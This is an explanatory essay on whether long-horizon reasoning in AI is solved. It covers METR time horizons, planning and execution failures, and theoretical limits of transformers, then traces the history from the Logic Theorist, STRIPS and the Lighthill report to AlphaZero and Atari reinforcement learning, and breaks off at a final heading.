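# Long-Horizon Reasoning in AI: Solved Problem or Fundamental Barrier?

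## What is long-horizon reasoning, and what would count as solving it?

Long-horizon reasoning is the ability to work through a problem with many steps, where later steps depend on earlier ones and mistakes have to be caught along the way. People rely on it to write software, prove theorems and run projects. Computer scientists have tried to give it to machines since the late 1950s. Some researchers now think that scaling today's language models is closing the gap between machines and people, while others think the design of these models prevents them from closing it. The two camps often misunderstand each other because "horizon", "barrier" and "solved" each have several meanings.

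Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice. An engineer finds that the shop's program resends the payment request when the payment service is slow to answer. She gives every order an identifier so that the payment service can reject repeats. The double charges stop, but another part of the program now cancels some paid orders because it treats any rejection as a failed payment. She fixes that too. The next morning the accounts come out too low, because a line of code that a colleague added years ago still subtracts an estimate for double charges.

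Nobody could have listed these problems at the start and divided them among three people. The evaluation group METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats this kind of debugging as the prime example of a long task, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. By contrast, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could take one each and a wrong answer to one wouldn't affect the others. Searching ten million words for a few hidden facts can be divided up in the same way. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) likewise places the difficulty in keeping progress coherent rather than in any single step. The worker needs an up-to-date record of the requirements, the actions already taken, the things produced and the facts discovered. An engineer who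 forgot that she had introduced the identifier would look for the missing orders in the wrong place.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The program is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Developers adjust the strengths of these connections by training the network on enormous amounts of text. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, the transformer's "attention" mechanism helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of the text. Every token passes through the same fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive stages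 of calculation can go into choosing one token.

A chain of thought gets around some of that limit. The model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, and each step becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. Developers improve this skill with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to reward. If a computer can check the result, as with a sum or code that comes with tests, the reward needs no human judge. Models trained to write long chains of thought are called reasoning models. Their chains of thought still have to fit, along with everything else, into the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time.

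An agent is a model running in a loop. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes the usual cycle: software calls the model, runs any tool calls in its output, adds the results to the text and calls the model again, until a stopping condition is met. The surrounding software, including its tools, memory and instructions, is called the scaffold or harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. The survey lists as an open problem how much of this ability comes from the model itself.

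They also distinguish between long context, which is a property of the model, long-term memory, which is a property of the whole system, and a long horizon, which is a property of the task. An agent with a small context window can work through a long task if its scaffold keeps summarising what has happened, but a summary may leave out a detail that matters, such as how the shop's program handles a rejection.

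### Four meanings of "horizon"

The most literal way to measure a task's length is to count its steps. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define the intrinsic horizon as the fewest actions an ideal worker would need to finish the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site takes eight. If an agent takes fifty actions on a simple job because it keeps failing at one part, the task is still short. The step horizon is a related count that describes the system instead of the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define it as the number of steps at which a model's chance of a flawless run drops below a chosen rate, usually 50%. Step counts are hard to compare between fields, though. Wang, Bai and colleagues note that a robot-control agent may fail completely at three steps in a row,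 while web agents cope well at similar counts.

METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the system will succeed at a given rate. A longer task doesn't necessarily have more steps, since a mathematician may need a week to reach a single insight, while a clerk can copy a thousand figures in an afternoon. Task length also depends on the expert's familiarity with the project. METR's experts are skilled but new to it, so a two-hour task is one that would take a freelancer or a new hire two hours. Someone who had worked on the project for years might need much less time.

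News reports often confuse an AI system's time horizon with how long it runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, and the gap can be far larger. In 2026 Anthropic had its Claude models translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years, but dozens of agents finished it in 11 days. A long run also proves little by itself, since an agent that makes no progress can run for days.

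Finally, "horizon" can mean how far ahead a decision has to look. The engineer could have stopped the double charges in ten minutes by blocking any second payment from the same card within an hour, but that would also block a customer who came back for something she forgot. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this danger. Call an agent greedy if it always takes the action it scores highest in its current situation, and suppose it scores action *a* above action *b*. Then for any number M, one can construct a world in which *a* leads to a total return of zero while the best available path returns at least M. Keeping several candidate paths does not help in the worst case if the same local scores rank them. Looking even one step ahead does help in some worlds where every greedy agent gets nothing.

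The theorem is sound, but it applies to a language model only if the model is greedy in this sense. Wang, Wu and colleagues treat chain-of-thought reasoning as greedy, but a model can write out what each fix would do to next month's orders before it picks one, which is at least a rough form of looking ahead. Their experiments do show how much an early choice can matter. A small model (Llama 3.1 8B by default) answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts, and when they forced the correct first move, the differences between greedy and forward-looking methods vanished.

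*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also provides some direct evidence about foresight inside models. It describes an attempt to predict a model's later reasoning from its internal states. The right continuation was among the top five guesses more than half the time for the next two steps, and prediction reached further only on tasks with a regular pattern. This suggests that models plan only a short way ahead internally, though a plan the model has already written into its context need not also be present in its internal states.

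### Planning, execution and knowledge

Sinha and colleagues divide the work into planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order), execution (carrying out those steps), and knowledge (information about the steps and how they fit together).

In the shop, planning, execution and knowledge fail in recognisably different ways. An agent plans badly if it rewrites the accounts before settling how the program should handle rejections, because it will have to redo the accounts. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an agent deleted a database backup before it had finished transferring the data. Execution fails when the agent makes a mistake in carrying out a correct plan, such as adding the identifier in only thirty-nine of the forty places it set out to change. In a knowledge failure, the agent may write flawless code based on the belief that the payment service returns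 "success" for a repeated request, when it returns "duplicate".

The remedies also differ. More careful planning will not help anyone find the fortieth place, and nobody can learn how the payment service behaves from a list of the forty places.

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. It was then given one word per turn and asked for the running total of the corresponding numbers. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Reasoning models last much longer, but the experiment shows that a model can have the plan and the ability to carry out each step, yet still fail because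 the task is long.

Wang, Bai and colleagues found instead that planning errors and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew longer, based on more than 3,100 runs on web, operating-system, database and robot-control tasks. The two results are compatible, since models that are given the plan can hardly fail at planning. Sorting failures by cause is also imprecise. A language model assigned the causes, and it agreed well with human labels on a sample of 40 runs (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the human labellers agreed less well with one another (0.61). One failure often has several causes, as when an agent plans badly because it has forgotten a constraint.

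### What "fundamental barrier" could mean

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models increasingly large versions of the same puzzles and found that accuracy fell to nearly zero past a certain size. They concluded that current approaches may be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning. The phrase does not specify what kind of barrier they found.

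In the strictest sense, a fundamental barrier means that no transformer could do long-horizon reasoning, whatever its training and budget. Establishing this takes a mathematical proof that applies to transformers as people actually use them, because a later model may pass the tests that current models fail. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) shows that what transformers can compute depends on whether they use a chain of thought. Without one, nearly all known results confine them to a limited class of problems called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. With a chain of thought of unlimited length, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. Anyone who argues for impossibility in principle therefore has to explain why the second result does not apply, for instance because real chains of thought are finite.

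A weaker claim is that a suitable transformer exists but that nobody can train it, or afford to run it. Theory offers less evidence on this claim because much of the literature concerns what transformers can express rather than what they can learn, as *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) is an exception. It shows that, under standard assumptions, a model that must learn a method that carries over to longer problems stays within TC⁰, even with a chain of thought. This limit no longer applies if the set of symbols available to the model can grow with the problem. Researchers can test this kind of claim by training models on short problems and testing them on long ones.

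Cost is easier to observe. The Fermat run produced about six billion tokens. Anthropic used an internal model similar to Claude Fable 5.1, which, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, has a list price of $50 for every million tokens it writes. At that price the run would cost about $300,000, before input text and staff time. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads the human project to formalise the theorem, had £1m over five years. One case does not show how costs grow with length, but it does show that AI can sometimes do work that would take experts years.

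"Barrier" also often describes something that nobody has done yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, listed tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform, including carrying out multi-day projects independently and solving maths problems that need novel insight. Before the end of the year, Claude had completed the 11-day Fermat project with only occasional instructions from a person, and AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis had produced new mathematics. A claim of this sort applies only as of a given date, and a single counterexample can refute it. It is unwise to infer either of the stronger claims from it.

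### What "solved" could mean

"Solved" can also mean different things. One meaning covers only verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check. For example, the shop could replay last month's orders and count the double charges, and Lean can check a proof. To show that AI has solved long-horizon reasoning in this sense, we would want it to succeed on new tasks of increasing length, often enough for people to depend on it. A 50% success rate is a useful measure but too low for a payment system, and METR does not report a horizon for 99% because measuring it would take many more tasks. The checks also have to be reliable. Chen and colleagues cite findings that a substantial share of successes on SWE-bench, a popular test of software repair, reflect weak tests or answers that had leaked into the training data.

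A claim to have solved long-horizon reasoning should also specify whether the model did it alone or with the help of other software. Anthropic's first attempts on Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a map of which theorems depended on which. The result therefore came from the model and the platform together. That is enough for a mathematician who wants a checked proof, but it doesn't show what the transformer can do unaided.

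Open-ended work also requires deciding what the goal involves, talking to other people, and noticing when the goal was wrong. If the shop's owner wants a checkout that customers trust, no test suite can show that the job is finished. Evidence that AI can do such work would have to come from projects delegated to it for weeks or months and judged by the people who have to live with the results. METR concedes that its own tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check is used.

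Figures from real delegation are scarcer. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own numbers from November 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Code is usually easier to check by machine than a judgement about a training run, so whether a computer can verify the result does not by itself predict where agents will succeed.

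## Why did earlier attempts, from the 1950s to the 2010s, fail at long chains of reasoning?

Before language models, AI programs proved theorems, planned a robot's route through several rooms, recommended treatments for infections and beat the best human players at chess and Go. Some completed long sequences of dependent steps without a mistake. But each worked only in a narrow domain where its designers had written down the rules or it could practise millions of times. None could have dealt with the online shop's double charges, where fixing one problem exposed another that nobody had described in advance.

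### The Logic Theorist and the combinatorial explosion

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon designed the Logic Theorist in the mid-1950s to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from a few logical axioms. The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, looking for an axiom or earlier theorem from which a permitted step would produce it. If that step needed another statement to be true, proving that statement became a new subproblem. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that one of the proofs was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's own, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was apparently unwilling to publish a paper with a program as co-author.

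In *Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine* (1957), Newell, Shaw and Simon reported that about half of the proofs took less than a minute, while a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose sharply with each additional step.

Earlier attempts failed because the number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with the length of the solution, a problem researchers call the combinatorial explosion. If a problem offers ten choices at each step and the solution takes twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster would need only about three years, but adding three steps to the problem would bring the time back to 3,200 years.

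A program can narrow the search with a heuristic, a rule of thumb that picks out promising choices without guaranteeing a solution. If the heuristic leaves two choices out of ten at each of twenty steps, about a million sequences remain, and the slower computer checks them in a thousandth of a second. At sixty steps, though, even two choices per step would take that computer more than 36 years. Dividing the problem helps more. Four independent stretches of five steps have only 400,000 sequences between them, even with all ten choices open at each step. Long-horizon tasks do not divide so neatly, so a program has to find parts that are nearly independent and deal with the places where they interact.

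A method built for one kind of problem can also avoid much of the search. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) recalls that the logician Hao Wang used results from mathematical logic to write a program that did much better than the Logic Theorist. The AI researchers replied that they wanted to find out how people would solve such problems. Wang's approach was better for proving those theorems, but it didn't help with problems that nobody had analysed so thoroughly.

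### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), kept its problem-solving method separate from the description of any particular problem. Using this method, called means-ends analysis, GPS compared the present situation with the goal, picked the most important difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If the action wasn't possible yet, GPS set a subgoal of making it possible.

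The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. Three discs are stacked on the left-hand peg of three, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to the right-hand peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The most important difference is that the large disc is on the wrong peg, but two discs are on top of it. Moving the medium disc to the middle peg therefore becomes a subgoal, which requires first moving the small disc to the right-hand peg. The small disc is then in the large one's way, so the player moves it onto the medium disc. The large disc can now move to the right-hand peg. By the same reasoning, the small disc then moves to the left-hand peg, the medium disc moves onto the large one, and the small disc moves onto the medium one, which completes the puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible.

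GPS could ignore most possible sequences because its designers had ranked the differences. A program that started with the small disc would move it to the right-hand peg at once and later have to undo the move. But people had to supply the objects, the actions and the ranking for every new kind of problem.

Means-ends analysis also gives poor guidance when a solution has to move away from the goal for a while. In another classic puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber any missionaries who are on the same bank. Halfway through, two people have to come back, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969) describes how George Ernst and Newell got GPS to solve this and ten other kinds of problem, most of them puzzles or short formal exercises.

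### Resolution

In *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965), John Alan Robinson reduced logical proof to a single rule suited to computers. Suppose a program is given the facts that every paid order ships and that order 7 is paid, and has to prove that order 7 ships. It assumes the opposite, "order 7 does not ship", and looks for a contradiction. It rewrites the first fact as "an order is unpaid or it ships", applies this to order 7, and combines the result with the assumption. The two parts about shipping cancel, leaving "order 7 is unpaid", which contradicts the given fact that order 7 is paid.

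Robinson proved that the rule is complete, which means that if a statement follows from the axioms, enough applications of the rule will reach a contradiction. But he could not guarantee that the number of applications would be manageable. A program with 100 statements has 4,950 pairs to try. If one pair in ten yields a new statement, the program then has 595 statements and 176,715 pairs. Most of the new statements are true but useless.

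Long proofs were still possible. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP, which used a related method for equations, took about eight days to prove the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. However, that problem had only a handful of short, exact axioms, while a robot or an office assistant needs thousands of facts, most of them irrelevant to what it is doing at any moment.

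### STRIPS and Shakey

Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera that moved among rooms containing large blocks. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described its planner in *STRIPS: A New Approach to the Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1971). STRIPS represented the world as a list of facts, called a state. Each action, called an operator, had preconditions that had to be true before the robot could use it, and effects that added facts to the list or deleted them. To push a box from one room to another, the robot had to be next to the box and the door had to be open. The planner then deleted the box's old location from the list and added the new one. STRIPS chose operators by means-ends analysis, as GPS did, and used a theorem prover to check whether their preconditions were true.

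Shakey could also recover from some errors. Fikes, Peter Hart and Nilsson explained in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972) that the robot kept a table of the facts each remaining part of its plan relied on. After each action, it compared the table with its current model of the world. It could then repeat an action that had failed, skip one that had become unnecessary, or make a new plan. This worked because the rooms were simple enough for a short list of facts to cover nearly everything that mattered.

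Even in a world this small, goals can interfere with each other. In Gerald Sussman's best-known example, block C sits on block A, block B is on the table beside them, and the planner has to put A on B and B on C. If it starts by putting A on B, it must later take A off again to move B. If it starts by putting B on C, it buries A under both. The three-step solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. A planner that finishes one goal before starting the next cannot find this solution, because it requires starting on one goal, switching to the other, and then returning to the first.

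### The Lighthill report and its critics

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he approved of work on industrial automation and on computer models of the nervous system. He was scathing about the general research in between, which he labelled "building robots". He singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion quickly cancelled out any benefit from faster computers. Programs succeeded only when their designers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about a particular domain.

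Lighthill applied the same argument to the most admired program of the day, Terry Winograd's, which let users converse in English about blocks on an imaginary table. The program needed a large computer and still responded slowly, even though its world was tiny. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending its methods to a much wider world.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, whose reply was published with Lighthill's report, wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and had developed heuristics to deal with it. He thought it irrelevant that people supplied the heuristics, because one purpose of the research was to find out how to express and use such knowledge. He conceded that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics. He also wrote that it was not yet possible to know whether heuristics would be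 enough for very large bodies of knowledge, and called Lighthill's doubts almost an act of faith.

John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, replied similarly in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointing out that "heuristic" usually means a device for reducing the combinatorial explosion. He also thought Lighthill had misunderstood chess programs. Lighthill attributed their skill to the formula for scoring positions, but experiments had shown that choosing which lines of play to examine mattered even more. McCarthy nevertheless admitted that some researchers had briefly been over-optimistic about general heuristics for theorem proving.

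Both sides accepted that the number of possibilities explodes combinatorially. They disagreed about whether anyone would find heuristics good enough for a broad domain, and by 1973 nobody had. Lighthill's critics correctly argued that the explosion rules out only blind search. But Lighthill was right that the successes so far had come from knowledge of one domain at a time, which was poor evidence that the methods would extend to others. His report badly damaged academic confidence in AI in Britain for almost a decade.

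### How hard is planning?

Two decades later, Tom Bylander gave a mathematical answer for STRIPS-type planners. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), he showed that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Bylander's planning problem is at least as hard as any other in this class, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast method works for all such problems. His result holds even if every operator has at most two preconditions and two effects.

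Long chains of reasoning were difficult partly because a problem with a short description can require an enormous plan. Thirty true-or-false facts allow more than a billion states, and one can define actions that force a planner to go through all of them in turn, like a counter running up to its maximum.

Bylander's theorem concerns the worst case, and it applies to human planners as much as to machines. Many ordinary problems are far easier because of their structure. With toy blocks, for example, putting every block on the table and then building the required towers always works and takes at most two moves per block. Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel's planner FF (2001) estimated the distance to the goal by ignoring anything that actions undo, and used this estimate to find long plans in many test domains. By then, a good planner could often do well with a complete and correct description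 of the problem, but getting such a description of a shop's software or a hospital ward was harder than the planning itself.

### Planning from the outline down

Earl Sacerdoti's ABSTRIPS, described in *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (1974), planned in outline before working out the details. It ranked preconditions by how difficult they were to bring about. Its outline respected only the most important ones, such as which room a box was in, and it then filled in details such as opening a door or moving next to the box. If it could not complete the details, it went back and changed the outline. The saving resembles the reduction from 10²⁰ sequences to 400,000, provided that the details of one part of the plan seldom interfere with those of another.

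Sacerdoti's later planner NOAH and its successors used task networks, in which people write recipes for breaking a large task into smaller ones. A recipe for changing payment provider might include opening an account, transferring customer records and switching over the checkout. The planner leaves steps unordered until it finds a conflict, such as switching over the checkout before the records have arrived. Leaving steps unordered also lets it interleave the goals in Sussman's block problem.

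Recipes capture what an expert knows about the order of work, and a planner with good ones hardly needs to search. But someone has to write them, and the planner can't handle a job that doesn't match any of them. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in *HTN Planning: Complexity and Expressivity* (1994) that in general task networks, where recipes can refer to themselves without restriction, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists.

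### Expert systems and Cyc

From the mid-1960s, as Newell tells it, some researchers came to believe that intelligence depended less on search than on large amounts of specific knowledge. By the mid-1970s this belief had helped produce expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Newell, who described himself as a partisan, doubted that the field had abandoned search, because search kept reappearing in the new programs, and where it didn't, the problems were very easy given the knowledge that people had put in.

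Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred rules. A typical rule identified the likely bacterium from its shape, its reaction to a stain and whether it grew without oxygen, and included a number for the strength of the evidence. MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer and prompted the doctor for any facts it could not derive.

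In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Victor Yu and colleagues had eight specialists judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them who or what had chosen each treatment. The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford medical faculty. The sample was small, but the study showed that a program with a few hundred rules could match specialists on a narrow question.

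The program could fail badly just outside that question, a weakness researchers call brittleness. McCarthy gave an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the disease long before the course ended. A doctor would also treat the diarrhoea. MYCIN had no rules about how a patient's condition changes from day to day, so it could not detect what its advice left out.

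In 1984, Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project, an attempt to write down common sense. He, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd argued in *CYC: Using Common Sense Knowledge to Overcome Brittleness and Knowledge Acquisition Bottlenecks* (1986) that a program with enough everyday knowledge could fall back on it when its specialist rules ran out, and could eventually learn more by reading. They expected the core to take about ten years, but staff were still adding to it three decades later. By then it held millions of statements, sorted into separate contexts so that assumptions in one would not contradict those in another.

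Cyc's progress is hard to judge because, as Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus noted in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it contained or could do. It did not become the general reasoner Lenat had hoped for. Each added fact also gave the program more possible combinations to search, so finding the relevant facts quickly became more important.

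### The frame problem

A planning program needs rules for what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called this difficulty the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). Suppose a program is told that a person has a telephone and then looks up a number. In ordinary logic, the program cannot infer that the person still has the telephone unless a separate rule states that looking up a number doesn't change that. With *m* actions and *n* changeable facts, a programmer might need *m* × *n* such rules. A hundred actions and a thousand facts would require up to 100,000.

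STRIPS avoided this by assuming that every fact stays true unless an operator deletes it. In 1991 Raymond Reiter found a compact way to express much the same assumption in logic. These methods largely solved the technical problem for actions whose direct effects someone could list.

Indirect effects are harder. When the shop's engineer stopped the double charges, a line of code she had not touched made the accounts wrong. A STRIPS planner could foresee this error only if the operator "add an identifier to each order" mentioned that line, so whoever wrote the operator would already have to know about it. Preconditions are similarly difficult because nobody can list everything that might prevent a car from starting. In a long task, such omissions accumulate, and the planner's description of the world becomes less accurate even though the plan remains logically correct. The program then has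 to detect the mismatch and identify which of its assumptions has failed.

### Chess and Go

Games avoid most of these difficulties because their rules specify every effect of every move. A chess program looks ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies, scores the positions it reaches, and works backward from those scores, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Once it finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move. At best, this technique, known as alpha-beta search, reduces the number of positions to roughly its square root, so the program can look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

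IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. According to Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2002), the computer examined more than 100 million positions a second and scored them using about 8,000 features. McCarthy had expected master-level chess to require programs that could represent general patterns of play. Faster search and careful engineering achieved much more than he had expected.

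Deep Blue usually looked about a dozen half-moves ahead, and further along forcing lines. A full game often lasts eighty half-moves or more, so it never planned a whole game. Instead, it used a formula to score the positions its search reached. If the formula correctly scores a position as good, the program doesn't need to work out how it will eventually win. A good scoring formula therefore turns a long problem into a series of shorter ones. Deep Blue's designers and the grandmasters who advised them had to build theirs specifically for chess, and nobody had managed to write a comparable one for Go.

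AlphaZero learned its evaluation by playing against itself. David Silver and colleagues described it in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (2018). Given a position, its neural network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then uses both. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

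Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result so far of searching that move, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c sets the balance between the two terms. A promising but little-explored move scores well at first. As visits accumulate, the results count for more. On reaching a new position, the search asks the network for an evaluation and uses it to update Q for every move along the path. After hundreds of these passes, AlphaZero plays a move that it has visited often.

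After each game, the training program adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimates of who will win towards the actual result. These adjustments improve the network, which in turn improves the next search. After 44 million games of chess against itself, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million.

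This largely met Sutherland's challenge of getting a program to create its own heuristics. AlphaZero still needed an exact simulator of the game, a clear result at the end, and the ability to start again as often as necessary. Its successor, MuZero (2020), learned its own model of each game, so it didn't need a simulator during search. It still had to be trained separately for each game, and it scored zero on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

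### Distant rewards

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores an underground temple full of traps. To earn the first points, the character has to climb down a ladder, cross to another platform, avoid a rolling skull and climb up to a key. A learning program that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far, so it receives no reward that would show which actions were useful. *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, describes DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. DQN matched or exceeded a professional tester on many of them but scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

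Even after a reward arrives, the program has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve the credit. Marvin Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). The usual solution is to learn a value for each situation, based on the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows. The step just before the reward gains value first, then the step before that. Over a thousand steps this can take a very long time, and random variation can obscure the reward's effect.

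Most such programs also give distant rewards less weight. They multiply a reward *n* steps away by γⁿ, where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. A reward of 1 at every step, starting now, is then worth a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This total, called the effective horizon, roughly measures how many steps ahead rewards still matter. DQN used a γ of 0.99, so its horizon was about 100 steps, or less than seven seconds of play at 15 decisions per second. A reward 1,000 steps away, or just over a minute, counted for about 0.004% of its full value. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the horizon to 1,000 steps, but each estimate then depends on many more uncertain events, and learning tends to become slower and less stable.

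In *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999), Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed shortening the chain by letting a program choose among options as well as single actions. An option is a small skill defined by the situations in which it can start, a rule for acting while it runs, and a condition for stopping. "Go to the door" might take a hundred movements but counts as one decision. A task of 1,000 steps would take only ten decisions if every option were that long.

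The framework makes it easy to use skills that someone has defined, but finding good ones is difficult. In their main example, Sutton, Precup and Singh supplied options for walking to the doorways of a four-room grid. In *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2017), Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup had a program learn its own options. They found that the options tended to shrink to single steps, which do not shorten the chain, unless the program was penalized for switching.

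Better exploration eventually solved *Montezuma's Revenge*. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues' Go-Explore (2019) stored promising positions, returned to them and explored from there, averaging more than 43,000 points. It could return reliably because the researchers let it reload saved states of the game. An engineer can't reset the real world in this way after customers have received the wrong bill. In 2020, Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues' Agent57 exceeded a standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari test set. It learned which discount factor and how much exploration suited each game.

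With enough practice, reinforcement learning could also handle much longer games. In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champion team at the video game Dota 2, in matches of about 45 minutes and 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that training took ten months and that the program received rewards for intermediate achievements, such as collecting gold, as well as for winning. It played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of its more than 100 characters. Programs in the 2010s could therefore learn to pursue distant rewards, but this took vast amounts of simulated experience and people who could specify what counted as progress along the way.

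### The forecasts

Simon and Newell predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving: The Next Advance in Operations Research* (1958) that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took almost forty years to come true. The theorem is harder to date, because people disagree about what counts as important and how much of the work the computer must do. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, but they had devised the argument themselves. The Robbins conjecture, which the program EQP proved in 1996, is a better fit.

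Broader forecasts were less accurate. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Two years later Minsky expected that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. By 1985, the field's main commercial products were expert systems for single, narrow jobs. A generation after Minsky's forecast, Deep Blue could play chess well enough to defeat Kasparov but had no ability to discuss the game.

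As Newell explains, the early programs each showed that a machine could do one well-defined task that is hard for people, but they could not do the supposedly trivial things that people call common sense. Theorem proving had been within reach because it needs so little knowledge of the world, but it was natural to assume that a machine capable of such hard tasks would soon manage the easy ones. McCarthy blamed the published predictions partly on faith in general formalisms such as GPS, whose inventors believed that any problem-solving ability could be expressed in them.

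Cautious forecasts could also be wrong. Lighthill reported a general view that nobody would build broad systems able to learn over a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century, and that proved correct. But he also thought handwriting recognition was completely out of reach, and by the late 1990s neural networks were reading millions of handwritten cheques a day. McCarthy expected strong computer chess too early, losing a £250 bet on it in 1978, but he also underestimated how far search alone could take it.

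### Knowledge, search and recovery together

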